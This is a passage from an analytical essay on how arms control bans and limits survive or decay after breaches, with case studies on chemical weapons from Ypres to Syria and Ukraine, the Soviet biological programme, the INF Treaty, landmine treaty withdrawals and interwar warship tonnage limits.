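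On these assumptions, the layered treaty is the strongest option for a decisive technology. Its outer limits let monitors detect violations before an attempt succeeds, and can make an attempt take longer. A bare prohibition would work as well only if attempts were easy to see from the start, or if every government capable of making one feared success more than it wanted the advantage success would bring. A purely incremental regime could also provide early warning, but if it relied on penalties imposed after a violation, it would deter only violations that left someone able to impose them.

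## How chemical weapons bans broke and recovered

Chemical weapons have never given a country lasting dominance, so other governments could still respond each time someone broke a ban on them. Their responses since 1899 have ranged from full retaliation to silence. This history can therefore help test whether a first breach destroys a categorical ban and whether small breaches lead to large ones.

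### From tear gas to mustard gas

The first modern ban, the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, signed at The Hague in July 1899, prohibited only the use of projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or ...". A shell that spread gas and also scattered metal was arguably legal, and so was gas released without a projectile. The declaration applied only to wars among its parties and stopped binding them if a non-party joined the fighting. Another Hague rule of 1899 banned "poison or poisoned arms", but governments and lawyers later disagreed about whether it covered gas.

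In August 1914 French troops used tear gas cartridges and grenades, of a kind made for the police, against the German advance. A 1971 history by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes what followed. At Neuve-Chapelle in October, German gunners fired shells that scattered lead balls packed in an irritant powder. The lead gave the shells a second purpose, which arguably kept them within the letter of the declaration, but they worked badly and the army gave them up. In January 1915 the Germans fired on the Russians with shells that held liquid tear gas and a reduced explosive charge, but the weather was too cold for the liquid to evaporate.

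Germany then turned to chlorine, which kills by damaging the lungs. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres in Belgium, German troops opened 5,730 cylinders along six kilometres of front and let the wind carry about 180 tonnes of gas over the French lines, and the defenders fled. Early accounts put the number of dead at 5,000, though British medical units recorded about 7,000 gas casualties, of whom 350 died. Those figures exclude men who died before reaching help.

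Germany could still argue that it had kept its promise because it had released the gas from cylinders, not projectiles. On the day after the attack, German radio denied that German troops had fired any shell whose sole purpose was to spread gas. This denial was close to the wording of the declaration but did not address the use of cylinders. Germany had also accused its enemies of firing gas shells. SIPRI dates the first accusation to 13 April, four days after German commanders ordered the chlorine attack.

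Britain first released chlorine at Loos in September 1915 and justified it as retaliation. From then on, each side could present its use of gas as a response to the other's. German troops used phosgene, a more poisonous lung agent, against the British that December. In February 1916 the French began firing phosgene shells, whose small bursting charge made it clear that they were meant to spread gas. In July 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which blisters the skin and so injures even soldiers wearing masks. By then the declaration no longer bound anyone, because the United States, which had never joined it, had entered the war in April. Artillery delivered about 1,900 tons of chemical agents in 1915 and 55,400 tons in 1918.

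Germany seems to have turned to lethal gas because its commanders wanted to break the deadlock in the trenches and tear gas was too weak to do it. This sequence resembles salami tactics, but Germany had hardly had a chance to learn what its enemies would tolerate. By SIPRI's dates, it decided to try lethal chemicals around December 1914, when its army had used an irritant in battle only once, with little effect. The chemist Fritz Haber proposed releasing gas from cylinders because artillery shells held too little to cover a large area.

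The small breaches probably helped bring on the large one at Ypres, by drawing chemists into weapons work and showing the limits of irritant shells. But they look more like a failed first attempt than a test of the enemy's resolve. The breach at Ypres is much more likely to have caused what followed. Britain retaliated within five months, and once both sides had masks against chlorine, each had a reason to look for something that would get past them.

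### The Geneva Protocol and its early breaches

Gas caused around 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including some 90,000 deaths, but did not decide the outcome. The 1899 Hague declaration had covered only projectiles whose sole object was to spread harmful gases. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 dropped those limits and prohibited any use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". It did not ban making or storing them, and it provided for no inspectors. Because Britain, France and other members reserved the right to retaliate in kind, the protocol in practice banned only first use.

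Italy, a party to the protocol, dropped and sprayed mustard gas from aircraft during its invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Ethiopia had no gas to retaliate with. The League of Nations had already imposed economic sanctions on Italy for the invasion itself, but these excluded oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936, after Italy had won. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas in China from 1937. Neither country was punished separately for using gas.

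A ban can survive a first unpunished breach, as the ban on gas warfare did. Although it had been broken before 1939, Britain and Germany promised each other at the start of the war not to use gas first. Both had prepared to use it, and most governments expected that somebody would. Yet neither used it in battle against the other, even when Germany faced total defeat.

*Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (Legro 1994) draws on military archives and histories to describe several incidents that could have ended the restraint on using gas but did not. In September 1939, Polish troops defending a bridge at Jasło used mustard gas, killing and injuring several Germans. German commanders assumed, correctly, that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German commanders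 received five reports of Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard-gas wounds, but the commanders decided the evidence was too thin to act on.

The British were just as reluctant. By 1942 they had reports that left little doubt that Japan was using gas in China, and the army thought it best to ignore them. In December 1943 German bombers hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard-gas bombs in the Italian port of Bari. The gas contaminated the harbour and drifted over the town, killing many people. The Allies censored the medical reports, and when they could no longer keep the secret, they prepared a statement that they would not use gas unless the enemy did first. At Anzio, also in Italy, a German shell set off an Allied gas store and the cloud drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander sent word that it was an accident, and his German counterpart believed him.

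### Norm, fear and military culture

Between the wars, governments singled out three kinds of warfare as illegitimate: the use of gas, submarine attacks on merchant ships, and the bombing of non-military targets. In 1939 the governments involved wanted to limit all three. The limits on submarines broke down soon after fighting began, those on bombing lasted longer before failing, and the limit on gas survived. Legro asked why accidents led to escalation in some of these cases but not in others.

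He found the answer in military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. The German navy considered attacks on trade central to its work, while the British navy planned to use submarines against warships. The Royal Air Force had taught since the First World War that bombing would break an enemy's morale, and it had lobbied for months to attack German cities before German crews accidentally bombed London in August 1940, so British leaders treated the accident as a reason to escalate. Hitler's air force had less faith in such bombing, and Germany had ignored earlier provocations.

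No major service in Britain or Germany wanted gas. British officers disliked the civilian chemists who came with it, and the air force did not want to carry it in place of explosives and incendiaries. German generals had built their doctrine on rapid movement, but gas equipment would have jammed their supply lines and gas casualties needed extensive care.

Legro's account fits all seven comparisons he drew across the three kinds of warfare. A rival theory, that armies at war always press to use whatever weapons they have, fits three. Legro judged the cases himself, so the perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems. But he took much of his evidence about each service from before the war, so he was not simply inferring its culture from its later behavior.

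Fear of retaliation, the simpler and more common explanation, accounts for only part of what happened. It explains well who was attacked with gas, since neither Ethiopia nor China could reply in kind. It also explains British silence in 1942, when the army worried that retaliating for China might bring unrestricted gas warfare to India, which was poorly protected. But it doesn't explain why the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against Japan in 1944, when India was no longer in danger.

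Fear of retaliation also fails to explain why armies did not use gas against enemies who had none. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in a chapter of *The Culture of National Security*, list the Spanish Civil War, Korea and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria as examples. The United States also did not use gas against Japan, even where gas would have given it a clear military advantage. Price and Tannenwald attribute much of this restraint to a norm that set gas apart from other weapons. That distinction had little to do with suffering. Legro notes that Allied troops burned Japanese soldiers alive in caves with flamethrowers, while some people considered gas illegitimate for the same task.

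The norm cannot be the whole explanation either, because governments had also condemned unrestricted submarine warfare and the bombing of civilians but used them anyway. Gas was different in Europe because the stigma, the fear of retaliation and the preferences of the armed services all favoured restraint. In Downs's terms, the ban was shallow there, because it required generals to give up something most of them did not want. Italy and Japan did want to use gas, and had little to fear from doing so. The protocol failed to protect their victims, but other governments kept observing it in their wars with each other.

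### Closing the gap on tear gas

States broke the ban again after 1945. The worst case was Iraq, which used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s and chemical weapons against the Kurdish town of Halabja in March 1988, killing thousands of civilians there. United Nations investigators confirmed chemical attacks during the war, but the Security Council did not impose sanctions for them. Still, the use of gas in combat has never returned to the scale of the First World War, according to SGR's *The legacy of chemical weapons, a century on from the ban*.

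Governments had also left the status of tear gas unsettled. The United States used large amounts of it in Vietnam and argued that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. Price and Tannenwald count Vietnam as a case of restraint, which is true only of lethal gas.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993, dealt with both weaknesses. It forbids states to make, hold or use chemical weapons, and it set up the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out inspections. Its members also promise not to use riot-control agents "as a method of warfare", so armies may not use tear gas in battle, though police still may, as stol.it's *Russland setzte Tränengas gegen ukrainische Truppen ein* explains.

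There is good reason for such a strict rule. Soldiers in a cloud of gas can't tell at once whether it is tear gas or something lethal, and may respond as if it were lethal. An army allowed to use tear gas can also keep the shells, training and supply lines it would need for deadlier agents. But whether a chemical breaks the rule depends on how people use it. Police can legally store tear-gas grenades, so finding one there isn't evidence of a violation. The same is true of chlorine, which has many industrial uses.

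### Syria

President Obama said in August 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a red line. By June 2013 American officials had concluded that President Assad's forces had used the nerve agent sarin several times on a small scale, killing between 100 and 150 people. The United States promised the rebels more military support but did not attack.

On 21 August 2013 Assad's forces fired sarin into Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. Al-jnaidi (2026), in *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تعيد لسوريا كامل حقوقها وامتيازاتها*, puts the dead at more than 1,400 and the injured at more than 10,000. The attack fits the theory of salami tactics better than the events of 1914 do, because the same government had already crossed the same announced line several times, with the same agent, and had met only a mild response. It doesn't prove the theory, because nobody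 outside the regime knows whether the earlier attacks had emboldened it, or whether its commanders expected to kill so many people at Ghouta.

After the large attack, Obama threatened air strikes, a response that the small ones had not drawn. Russia and the United States then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria joined the convention in September 2013. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations finished its work there in August 2014, after Syria's declared stockpile had been destroyed.

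But Syria had not declared everything. It listed 26 sites, and the OPCW has reason to believe there were about 100 more, according to the Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Government forces also began dropping chlorine in 2014, before the mission ended, and used sarin again in 2017. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in response that year, and struck again with Britain and France in 2018 after another gas attack.

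The deal removed much of a dangerous arsenal but did not stop the violations. After losing most of its sarin, the regime turned mainly to a weaker agent that it could buy as an industrial chemical. The more serious breaches came first, the reverse of the usual picture of escalation. A violator facing a strong response may switch to breaches that are harder to prove and less likely to provoke another such response.

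In April 2021 the convention's members suspended some of Syria's rights, including its vote, after the OPCW had attributed chemical attacks in Ltamenah in 2017 and Saraqib in 2018 to Assad's regime. No member had received that penalty before. The suspension came almost eight years after the Ghouta attack, and i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls it largely symbolic. Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew him in December 2024.

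The suspension proved useful once Syria had a government that wanted to comply. The new authorities opened undeclared sites to inspectors, who announced in May 2026 that dozens of chemical bombs and rockets had turned up there. In July the OPCW's executive council restored Syria's rights and approved plans to destroy part of the stock. If the other members had expelled Syria or dropped their own obligations after Ghouta, the new government would have had much less to return to.

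### Ukraine

Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile under the convention by September 2017. Britain accuses it of using a Novichok nerve agent in an attack on British soil six months later, and of poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020. In Ukraine the main accusation concerns tear gas. According to the Kyiv Independent's *UN watchdog confirms riot control agent used on Ukraine battlefield*, Russian drones drop gas grenades into trenches to drive soldiers into the open, where other drones and artillery can kill them. Calling tear gas non-lethal is misleading when armies use it this way.

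In May 2024 the OPCW still considered both sides' claims "insufficiently substantiated". That November it confirmed that two laboratories had found CS, a common tear gas, in a grenade and in soil from a Ukrainian trench. It did not say who had dropped the grenade. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent (Chemistry World, *OPCW confirms Russia likely used riot control agent CS gas in Ukraine*).

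In November 2026, Ukraine sent the other members its own investigation of the same attack. It traced the grenade from a Russian state factory to an arsenal and then to front-line units, according to UNN's *Ukraine has submitted to the States Parties to the Convention the results*. OPCW experts supported the work and confirmed that its procedures met the organisation's standards, but the OPCW has not itself identified the culprit. On 25 November, 34 countries and the European Union urged Russia to stop and called for the OPCW to identify the culprit, Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot agent* reports. Russia denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of using them.

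The violations appear to have become more frequent. Ukraine counted about 4,600 gas attacks from February 2023 to October 2024, or roughly 220 a month, and its total has since passed 14,000, which implies nearly 400 a month. Better recording may explain some of the increase. As for severity, Britain's latest accusations about the battlefield concern riot-control agents and unspecified toxic chemicals, not nerve agents. After more than four years of war, the use of tear gas has not escalated to anything like Ypres, even though Russia's army has also been trying to break a deadlock. Drones and artillery may be more useful to it than lethal gas, and it also has reason to fear how other governments would respond to its use.

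The other members have imposed sanctions on Russian officials, military units and suppliers, and have kept Russia off the OPCW's executive council. On 24 November Russia failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to UA.News' *Russia lost the election to the OPCW's governing body for the fourth time*. Russia remains a member of the convention, and these penalties have evidently not stopped the attacks.

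Britain told the other members that the norm was under more pressure than at any time since governments signed the convention (the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*). The Ghouta attack killed far more people than Russia's chemical attacks in Ukraine. But Russia is harder to force into compliance than Syria because nobody can credibly threaten to bomb it, and the convention sends grave cases to the United Nations, where Russia has a veto in the Security Council. The ban has lost much of its power to protect Ukrainian soldiers from tear gas. It still binds the other members, and none of them has claimed the right to retaliate with gas that Britain and France reserved when they joined the Geneva Protocol.

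## Biological weapons, missiles and landmines after a breach or withdrawal

Most breaches of the ban on gas became public quickly, and the modern version of that ban has inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has never had inspectors, and its worst violator hid a weapons programme for most of two decades.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon gave up biological weapons in November 1969, before any treaty required it. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, he was under pressure at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam. Governments began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

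The Soviet Union also signed, then expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said he had long assumed the Americans were cheating as well. Without inspections, the United States had no good way to show that it was complying.

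In spring 1979, workers at a military anthrax plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and did not replace it. The machinery ran for several hours and blew anthrax outside. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives the Soviet count as 96 cases and 66 deaths, though witnesses put the deaths at about 105. The true toll is unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Natural anthrax almost always infects the skin, so an outbreak of lung infections would have pointed to a release. However, foreign governments could not send anyone to examine the patients.

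*Russian Arms Control Compliance* (Ford, 2020) traces American officials' accusations against Moscow through the US government's compliance reports. In the first report, in 1984, the government stated that Moscow had an offensive biological weapons programme and accused it of involvement in the use of toxins. Many outside scientists came to doubt the toxin charge. Governments without good intelligence of their own could not easily tell which accusation was sound.

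Ignorance is therefore only part of the reason the treaty survived. The United States believed the Soviet Union was violating the ban on a large scale, and stayed in anyway. It had already decided it could do without biological weapons, and it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. Leaving would have gained it little and given other countries an excuse to arm. The treaty also offered little way to punish a violator. Members could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

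In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the Soviet biological weapons programme had continued after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. No member withdrew in response. This is better evidence of the ban's strength than the fact that members stayed while they only suspected cheating. It was not a severe test, though, because the government that had cheated no longer existed and its successor was promising to stop, and more states might have copied a superpower that refused to.

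Members tried to repair the treaty by negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and defensive laboratories. The American refusal was decisive, though others had reservations too, and Tefera and colleagues blame major powers in general for blocking the protocol.

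The original violation has never been fully resolved. In its 2005 report, the United States still judged that Russia had an offensive programme. By 2010 the American reports found no sign that Russian research served a forbidden purpose, but they could not establish whether Russia had destroyed what it inherited or converted it to peaceful use. The United States still could not establish this in its 2020 report, 28 years after Yeltsin's admission.

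The Biological Weapons Convention failed to protect its members from the Soviet Union, which built biological weapons while its main rival had none. The breach did limited damage to the treaty itself, because Moscow lied about the programme instead of claiming a right to it and so gave other governments no precedent to cite. But the treaty held partly because members were mistaken about who was complying, and that would be no help against a technology that let its first possessor win outright.

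### The 9M729 missile

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had much stronger verification but still collapsed. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads.

The INF Treaty grew out of NATO's 1979 decision to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate lower limits. Two years later the United States proposed that neither side have any such missiles. The Soviet Union, which had already deployed its own, offered only partial cuts. Mikhail Gorbachev eventually accepted zero and pressed to eliminate shorter-range missiles too. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles (Thielmann, *Can the INF Treaty Survive?*, 2017).

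The INF Treaty banned every missile in its category, but an almost identical cruise missile was legal if a ship or aircraft carried it. The treaty also let each side test such missiles on land from a fixed launcher used only for tests. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (November 2018), Russia used this exception to conceal a violation. It first flew a new missile, the 9M729, well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, and then flew the same missile less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each flight looked legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range.

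The tests began in 2008, but the United States took years to act on them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019), the Obama administration told Congress of its concerns in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in May 2013 and accused Russia publicly in July 2014. Some senators suspected that officials had kept quiet to help another treaty, New START, through the Senate. Officials said they had not known at first that the missile was meant to be launched from the ground, which is plausible given how Russia ran the tests. On-site inspections under the treaty had also ended in 2001.

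Russia denied violating the treaty. For years it would not acknowledge that the missile existed. When Washington published the missile's designation in late 2017, Russian officials said it was an upgraded version of a legal missile and had flown less than 480 kilometres at its maximum range. In January 2019 they showed its canister to foreign military attachés and said the missile was longer than its predecessor only because it had a bigger warhead and guidance system. American officials did not attend, because inspecting a canister does not reveal a missile's range. A single test flight does not reveal it either, because the treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

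Russia made three counter-accusations, about American target missiles, armed drones and, most seriously, the Mk-41 launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania. Warships use Mk-41 launchers to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, and Moscow argued that putting the same launcher on land broke the treaty. Washington replied that the Romanian version lacked the necessary software and equipment, and that nobody had ever fired a ground-launched cruise missile from it. The American case was better on the treaty's wording, but the launchers looked much alike from outside, and the treaty did not require them to differ visibly. Thielmann proposed in 2017 that each side let the other inspect the disputed equipment.

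For several years the United States tried measures short of leaving the treaty. It convened the treaty's dispute commission in November 2016, for the first time in 13 years, and again in December 2017. It imposed economic measures on the organisations that developed and built the missile, and began research, within the treaty's rules, on a missile of its own. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. While the two governments talked, Russia went from testing the missile to producing it, moved one battalion to an operational base in December 2016, and had deployed four by 2019. Russia may, however, have intended to deploy the missile all along, whatever the United States did.

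Most of the penalties available to NATO would also have hurt its own members. The Valdai Club's *Five Ways to Counter INF Violations* (2019) reviewed the options. Germany did not want to give up a gas pipeline from Russia. Missile defences could protect a base or a port from low-flying cruise missiles, but not a whole country. In a crisis, Russia might mistake the arrival of American bombers for the start of an attack, or a conventional missile from a submarine for a nuclear one. New American missiles on European soil would have divided the alliance.

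On 20 October 2018 President Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. In December his administration declared Russia in material breach and gave it 60 days to comply. In January Russia offered to display the missile if the United States demonstrated that the launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles, but the United States would accept only the missile's destruction. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, eleven years after the missile's first tests.

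Both governments had reasons besides the breach to want the treaty gone, so its end is not a clear case of a breach destroying a categorical ban. Trump cited China, which had never joined and was building the missiles that the two parties had renounced. In 2007, Russia's defence minister told his American counterpart that Moscow wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The two parties tried that year to make the treaty worldwide, but no other country joined.

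Russia could have withdrawn lawfully with six months' notice. American intelligence thought Russia cheated instead to keep the United States bound by the treaty while Russia built its own missiles. Secretary of Defense James Mattis said in 2017 that the violation gave Russia no significant military advantage. He worried more that letting it stand could weaken other arms control agreements.

### Looking for a second limit

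After the ban ended, the United States and Russia never agreed on a narrower one. In 2019 President Putin declared that Russia would not deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until American ones appeared there. NATO rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. Putin added an offer of mutual inspections in 2020 (Liang, 2025, *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*). In December 2021 Russia instead proposed that neither side place such missiles within range of the other's territory. Washington was willing to discuss restrictions, but it left the talks after Russia invaded Ukraine.

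Russia dropped its moratorium on 4 August 2025, saying that the conditions for it no longer existed (TASS, *Russia no longer considers itself bound by moratorium*). It pointed to Typhon, a mobile American launcher that had taken part in exercises in the Philippines and Australia. Typhon uses a variant of the Mk-41 and can fire Tomahawks from land. This makes Moscow's old complaint about the launchers in Romania look less far-fetched, though it does not show that those launchers could do the same. By then Russia had used a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, against Ukraine and begun serial production of it. Schelling had warned that enemies who lose one clear limit may fail to find another, and here they failed even though both sides had made proposals.

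Ford notes that American reports up to 2020 consistently found Russia in compliance with New START's numerical limits while it was violating the INF Treaty's ban. The most likely explanation is that Russia still wanted limits on long-range American missiles but no longer wanted the INF Treaty. The INF case therefore does not show whether bans are generally weaker or stronger than ceilings.

### The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

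Governments agreed the bans on anti-personnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) without waiting for the major powers. Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and some lie unexploded for years. In 2007, a group of states started separate talks on cluster munitions to get around the consensus rule in the UN talks on conventional weapons. Tefera and colleagues describe how these states committed to a goal beforehand, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and admitted campaign groups. The landmine ban had come about in a similar way a decade earlier.

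The method produced strict rules, but many of the countries most likely to use landmines have not joined the treaty. The United States, Russia, China and India are among the 35 states outside it, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*. Even so, the treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million mines.

The Mine Ban Treaty also seems to have influenced countries outside it for a time. The United States never joined, but for two decades it produced no new anti-personnel mines and used them in only one known incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. That restraint later weakened. President Biden sent mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in December 2025 the Trump administration lifted the geographical limits on their use (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*).

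Lithuania was the first member to leave either the cluster munitions convention or the landmine treaty. Its parliament voted in July 2024 to quit the cluster munitions convention, and the exits from the landmine treaty followed. The ICRC said that no state had denounced a global humanitarian treaty before. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions States Should Uphold Ban Treaty* (2025) reports that at least 47 countries condemned Lithuania's decision.

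| State | Treaty | Announcement | Formal notice | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | July 2024 | September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 18 March 2025 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Poland | Landmines | 18 March 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |
| Finland | Landmines | April 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |

The March 2025 announcements were joint recommendations by four defence ministers, which their governments then adopted. The Polish Ministry of National Defence's *Statement by the Estonian, Latvian, Lithuanian, and Polish Ministers of Defence* (2025) says that military threats to the NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had greatly increased, and that their forces needed freedom to choose their weapons. The ministers promised to keep protecting civilians in war. Finland, which has a 1,340-kilometre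 border with Russia, gave similar reasons. Arms Control Today's *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty* points out that the United States had also recently suggested that it might attach conditions to defending its allies.

The landmine treaty went from 166 members to 162 after five left and Lebanon joined (Human Rights Watch, *Landmines*, 2026). The cluster munitions convention had 112 members in September 2025, after Lithuania left and Vanuatu joined (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, 2025).

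These totals don't show how many mines the exiting states plan to acquire. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is more than a quarter of all the mines that members have destroyed since the treaty began. Finland wants a million, with production starting in 2028.

When campaigners announced the consequences of the withdrawals, they also reported that mines and other explosive remnants had killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. The withdrawals cannot have caused that total, because the first ones from the landmine treaty took effect four days before the year ended. Half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which are not parties to the treaty.

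### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine wanted the same freedom as its neighbours but could not leave the landmine treaty while it was at war. Both treaties require six months' notice, and a member in an armed conflict when the notice runs out stays bound until the conflict ends. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the landmine treaty for the duration of the war. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension. Ukraine has since produced and used anti-personnel mines, including some dropped from drones.

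The drafters evidently wanted to stop members from abandoning the ban when they were most tempted to use mines. But the rule also gives a country that expects an invasion a reason to leave early. If Finland had waited for Russian troops to cross the border, it would have had to fight without mines or break the treaty. The threatened states also could not suspend their obligations in response to a Russian violation, since Russia never joined.

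### Cascade or common threat

The sequence resembles an exit cascade in some ways. Lithuania left one treaty, and within nine months of its parliament's vote, five governments had announced that they wanted to leave another. Humanity & Inclusion, a charity that helps people injured by mines, had warned that the first exit might encourage others. The four defence ministers also acted together, perhaps because each expected less criticism that way.

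A shared fear of Russia explains most of the facts more simply. Every country that left the landmine convention borders Russia, all gave the same reason, and four of them announced their withdrawal on the same day. No country in another region has followed, and Lebanon joined during a conflict. Only Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention, but this is weak evidence either way because the other four had never joined it. Notes from Poland's *Poland and Baltic states plan to withdraw from anti landmine convention* (2025) reports that Poland's prime minister spoke of leaving it anyway.

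Norway is an exception to both explanations. It also borders Russia and saw its neighbours leave, but it stayed in the landmine treaty. Its government probably had less military use for mines than Finland's, because Norway's border with Russia is shorter, and more to lose politically by leaving, because Norway had helped to create both bans.

A real cascade could still develop through the arms trade. Most potential suppliers remain in the treaty, which bars them from selling anti-personnel mines, so a country that leaves may struggle to buy them. The Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that Finnish officers see possible customers in Poland and the Baltic states. Polish officials have also raised the idea of exporting to allies. Once Finnish and Polish factories are running, leaving will be more useful to the next country than it was to the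 first, because mines will be easier to buy. The clearest evidence of a cascade would be an exit by a state that Russia does not threaten.

### When others copy a violation

*Why International Norms Disappear Sometimes* (Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn, 2012) argues that a norm is in danger when some states break it, nobody punishes them, and other states begin to do the same.

Of these conditions, whether other states copy the defector best distinguishes the three cases. Nobody seriously punished the Soviet Union for its biological weapons, yet the ban survived because few members wanted such weapons and the Soviet Union hid its program. The INF Treaty had only two main parties, so when the United States stopped observing it in response to Russia, no wider group remained to uphold the ban. The landmine treaty falls between these two cases. Several members have followed one another in withdrawing,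 but 162 states remain, and most have no evident plans to acquire mines.

Whether other states copy a breach or withdrawal is of limited use for predicting whether a norm will decay, because widespread copying is partly the decay itself. A government drafting a ban would learn more by asking how many member states would want the weapon if a rival had it. Few would have wanted biological weapons, perhaps because the major powers had nuclear weapons and most other states saw little military use for germs. Whether a state would want landmines depends on its geography, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed the answer for a handful of countries at once.

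The three cases also suggest that lawful withdrawal can hurt a norm more than secret cheating. The Soviet Union and Russia both denied their violations, and so continued to treat the bans as rules a respectable government should obey. Poland and Finland argue openly that a democracy may need landmines and can use them responsibly. Finnish officers say they would record where they laid the mines and remove them afterwards. This is an argument for allowing some mines instead of none, and other governments can adopt it without embarrassment.

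Withdrawal, however, lets the remaining members know who has left and when, so they can plan for it, whereas the Soviet Union's rivals spent years guessing whether it was complying. The five states that left the landmine treaty also completed their notice periods, which supports the general expectation that governments keep promises until they have lawfully ended them. A treaty with no exit would have lost that benefit and might have led to more cases like Ukraine's.

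## Whether small violations of numerical limits grow

A state can exceed a treaty's ceiling on warships or uranium by 1 per cent and remain a member, whereas it either belongs to the landmine treaty or has left it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration told Congress that some Soviet violations had little military significance in themselves but, if nobody answered them, could become "precedents for future, more threatening violations" (reproduced in Koch, Scheber and Guthe, *Securing Compliance with Arms Control Agreements*, 2018). The warning applies the theory of salami tactics to treaties.

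Five disputes over partial limits, from the 1920s to the 2020s, offer a rough check on whether small violations grow. In several, a small excess stayed small for years although nobody did much about it. Where the excess grew, the violator usually had broader objections to the agreement, so it is hard to tell whether those objections or the lack of a response caused the growth.

### Overweight warships

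The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the battle fleets of five powers. Japan was allowed three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. The treaty also limited each battleship to 35,000 tons, each cruiser to 10,000 and each aircraft carrier to 27,000, but each country could build two carriers of up to 33,000 tons from hulls it would otherwise have scrapped.

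The United States used that exception for the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, which entered service in 1927 at close to 36,000 tons each, about 9 per cent over the limit. The navy still listed them at 33,000 tons, explaining in a footnote that the figure excluded weight added for defence against air and submarine attack. The treaty allowed 3,000 extra tons for that purpose, but in a clause about rebuilding older ships. The American reading was doubtful, but the other powers let it pass. The United States did not use this success to go further. Its first cruiser built under the treaty, the *Pensacola*, was about 900 tons under the limit for cruisers.

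Japan and Italy exceeded the limits more often and were less open about it. Japan's *Takao*-class cruisers, declared at just under 10,000 tons, displaced more than 11,000. The later *Mogami* class, announced at 8,500 tons, also ended up above 11,000, partly because engineers had to strengthen hulls that had proved too weak. Italy's four *Zara*-class cruisers weighed between 11,300 and 11,700 tons. The treaty provided for no inspections, so rivals had to estimate a ship's weight from its size and speed. When one of the Italian cruisers put into Gibraltar for repairs in 1936, British dockyard staff found that it was well over the limit, but Britain did not make an issue of it.

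Italy then completed battleships of more than 40,000 tons against a limit of 35,000. British silence in 1936 cannot have encouraged Italy to start the first two, because it had begun them in 1934, before the discovery at Gibraltar. The excess was also about the same in proportion to the limits, some 15 per cent for the cruisers and 16 per cent for the battleships. Italian designers seem to have regularly overrun the limits.

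The London Naval Treaty of 1930 extended fleet limits to smaller warships and added an escalator clause. If a country not bound by the limits built ships that threatened a member's security, that member could announce how far it would exceed its quota and why, and the other members could then add ships in proportion. Britain used the clause in 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers. An escalator clause lets a member openly exceed its quota without violating the treaty, so the rest of the agreement stays in force.

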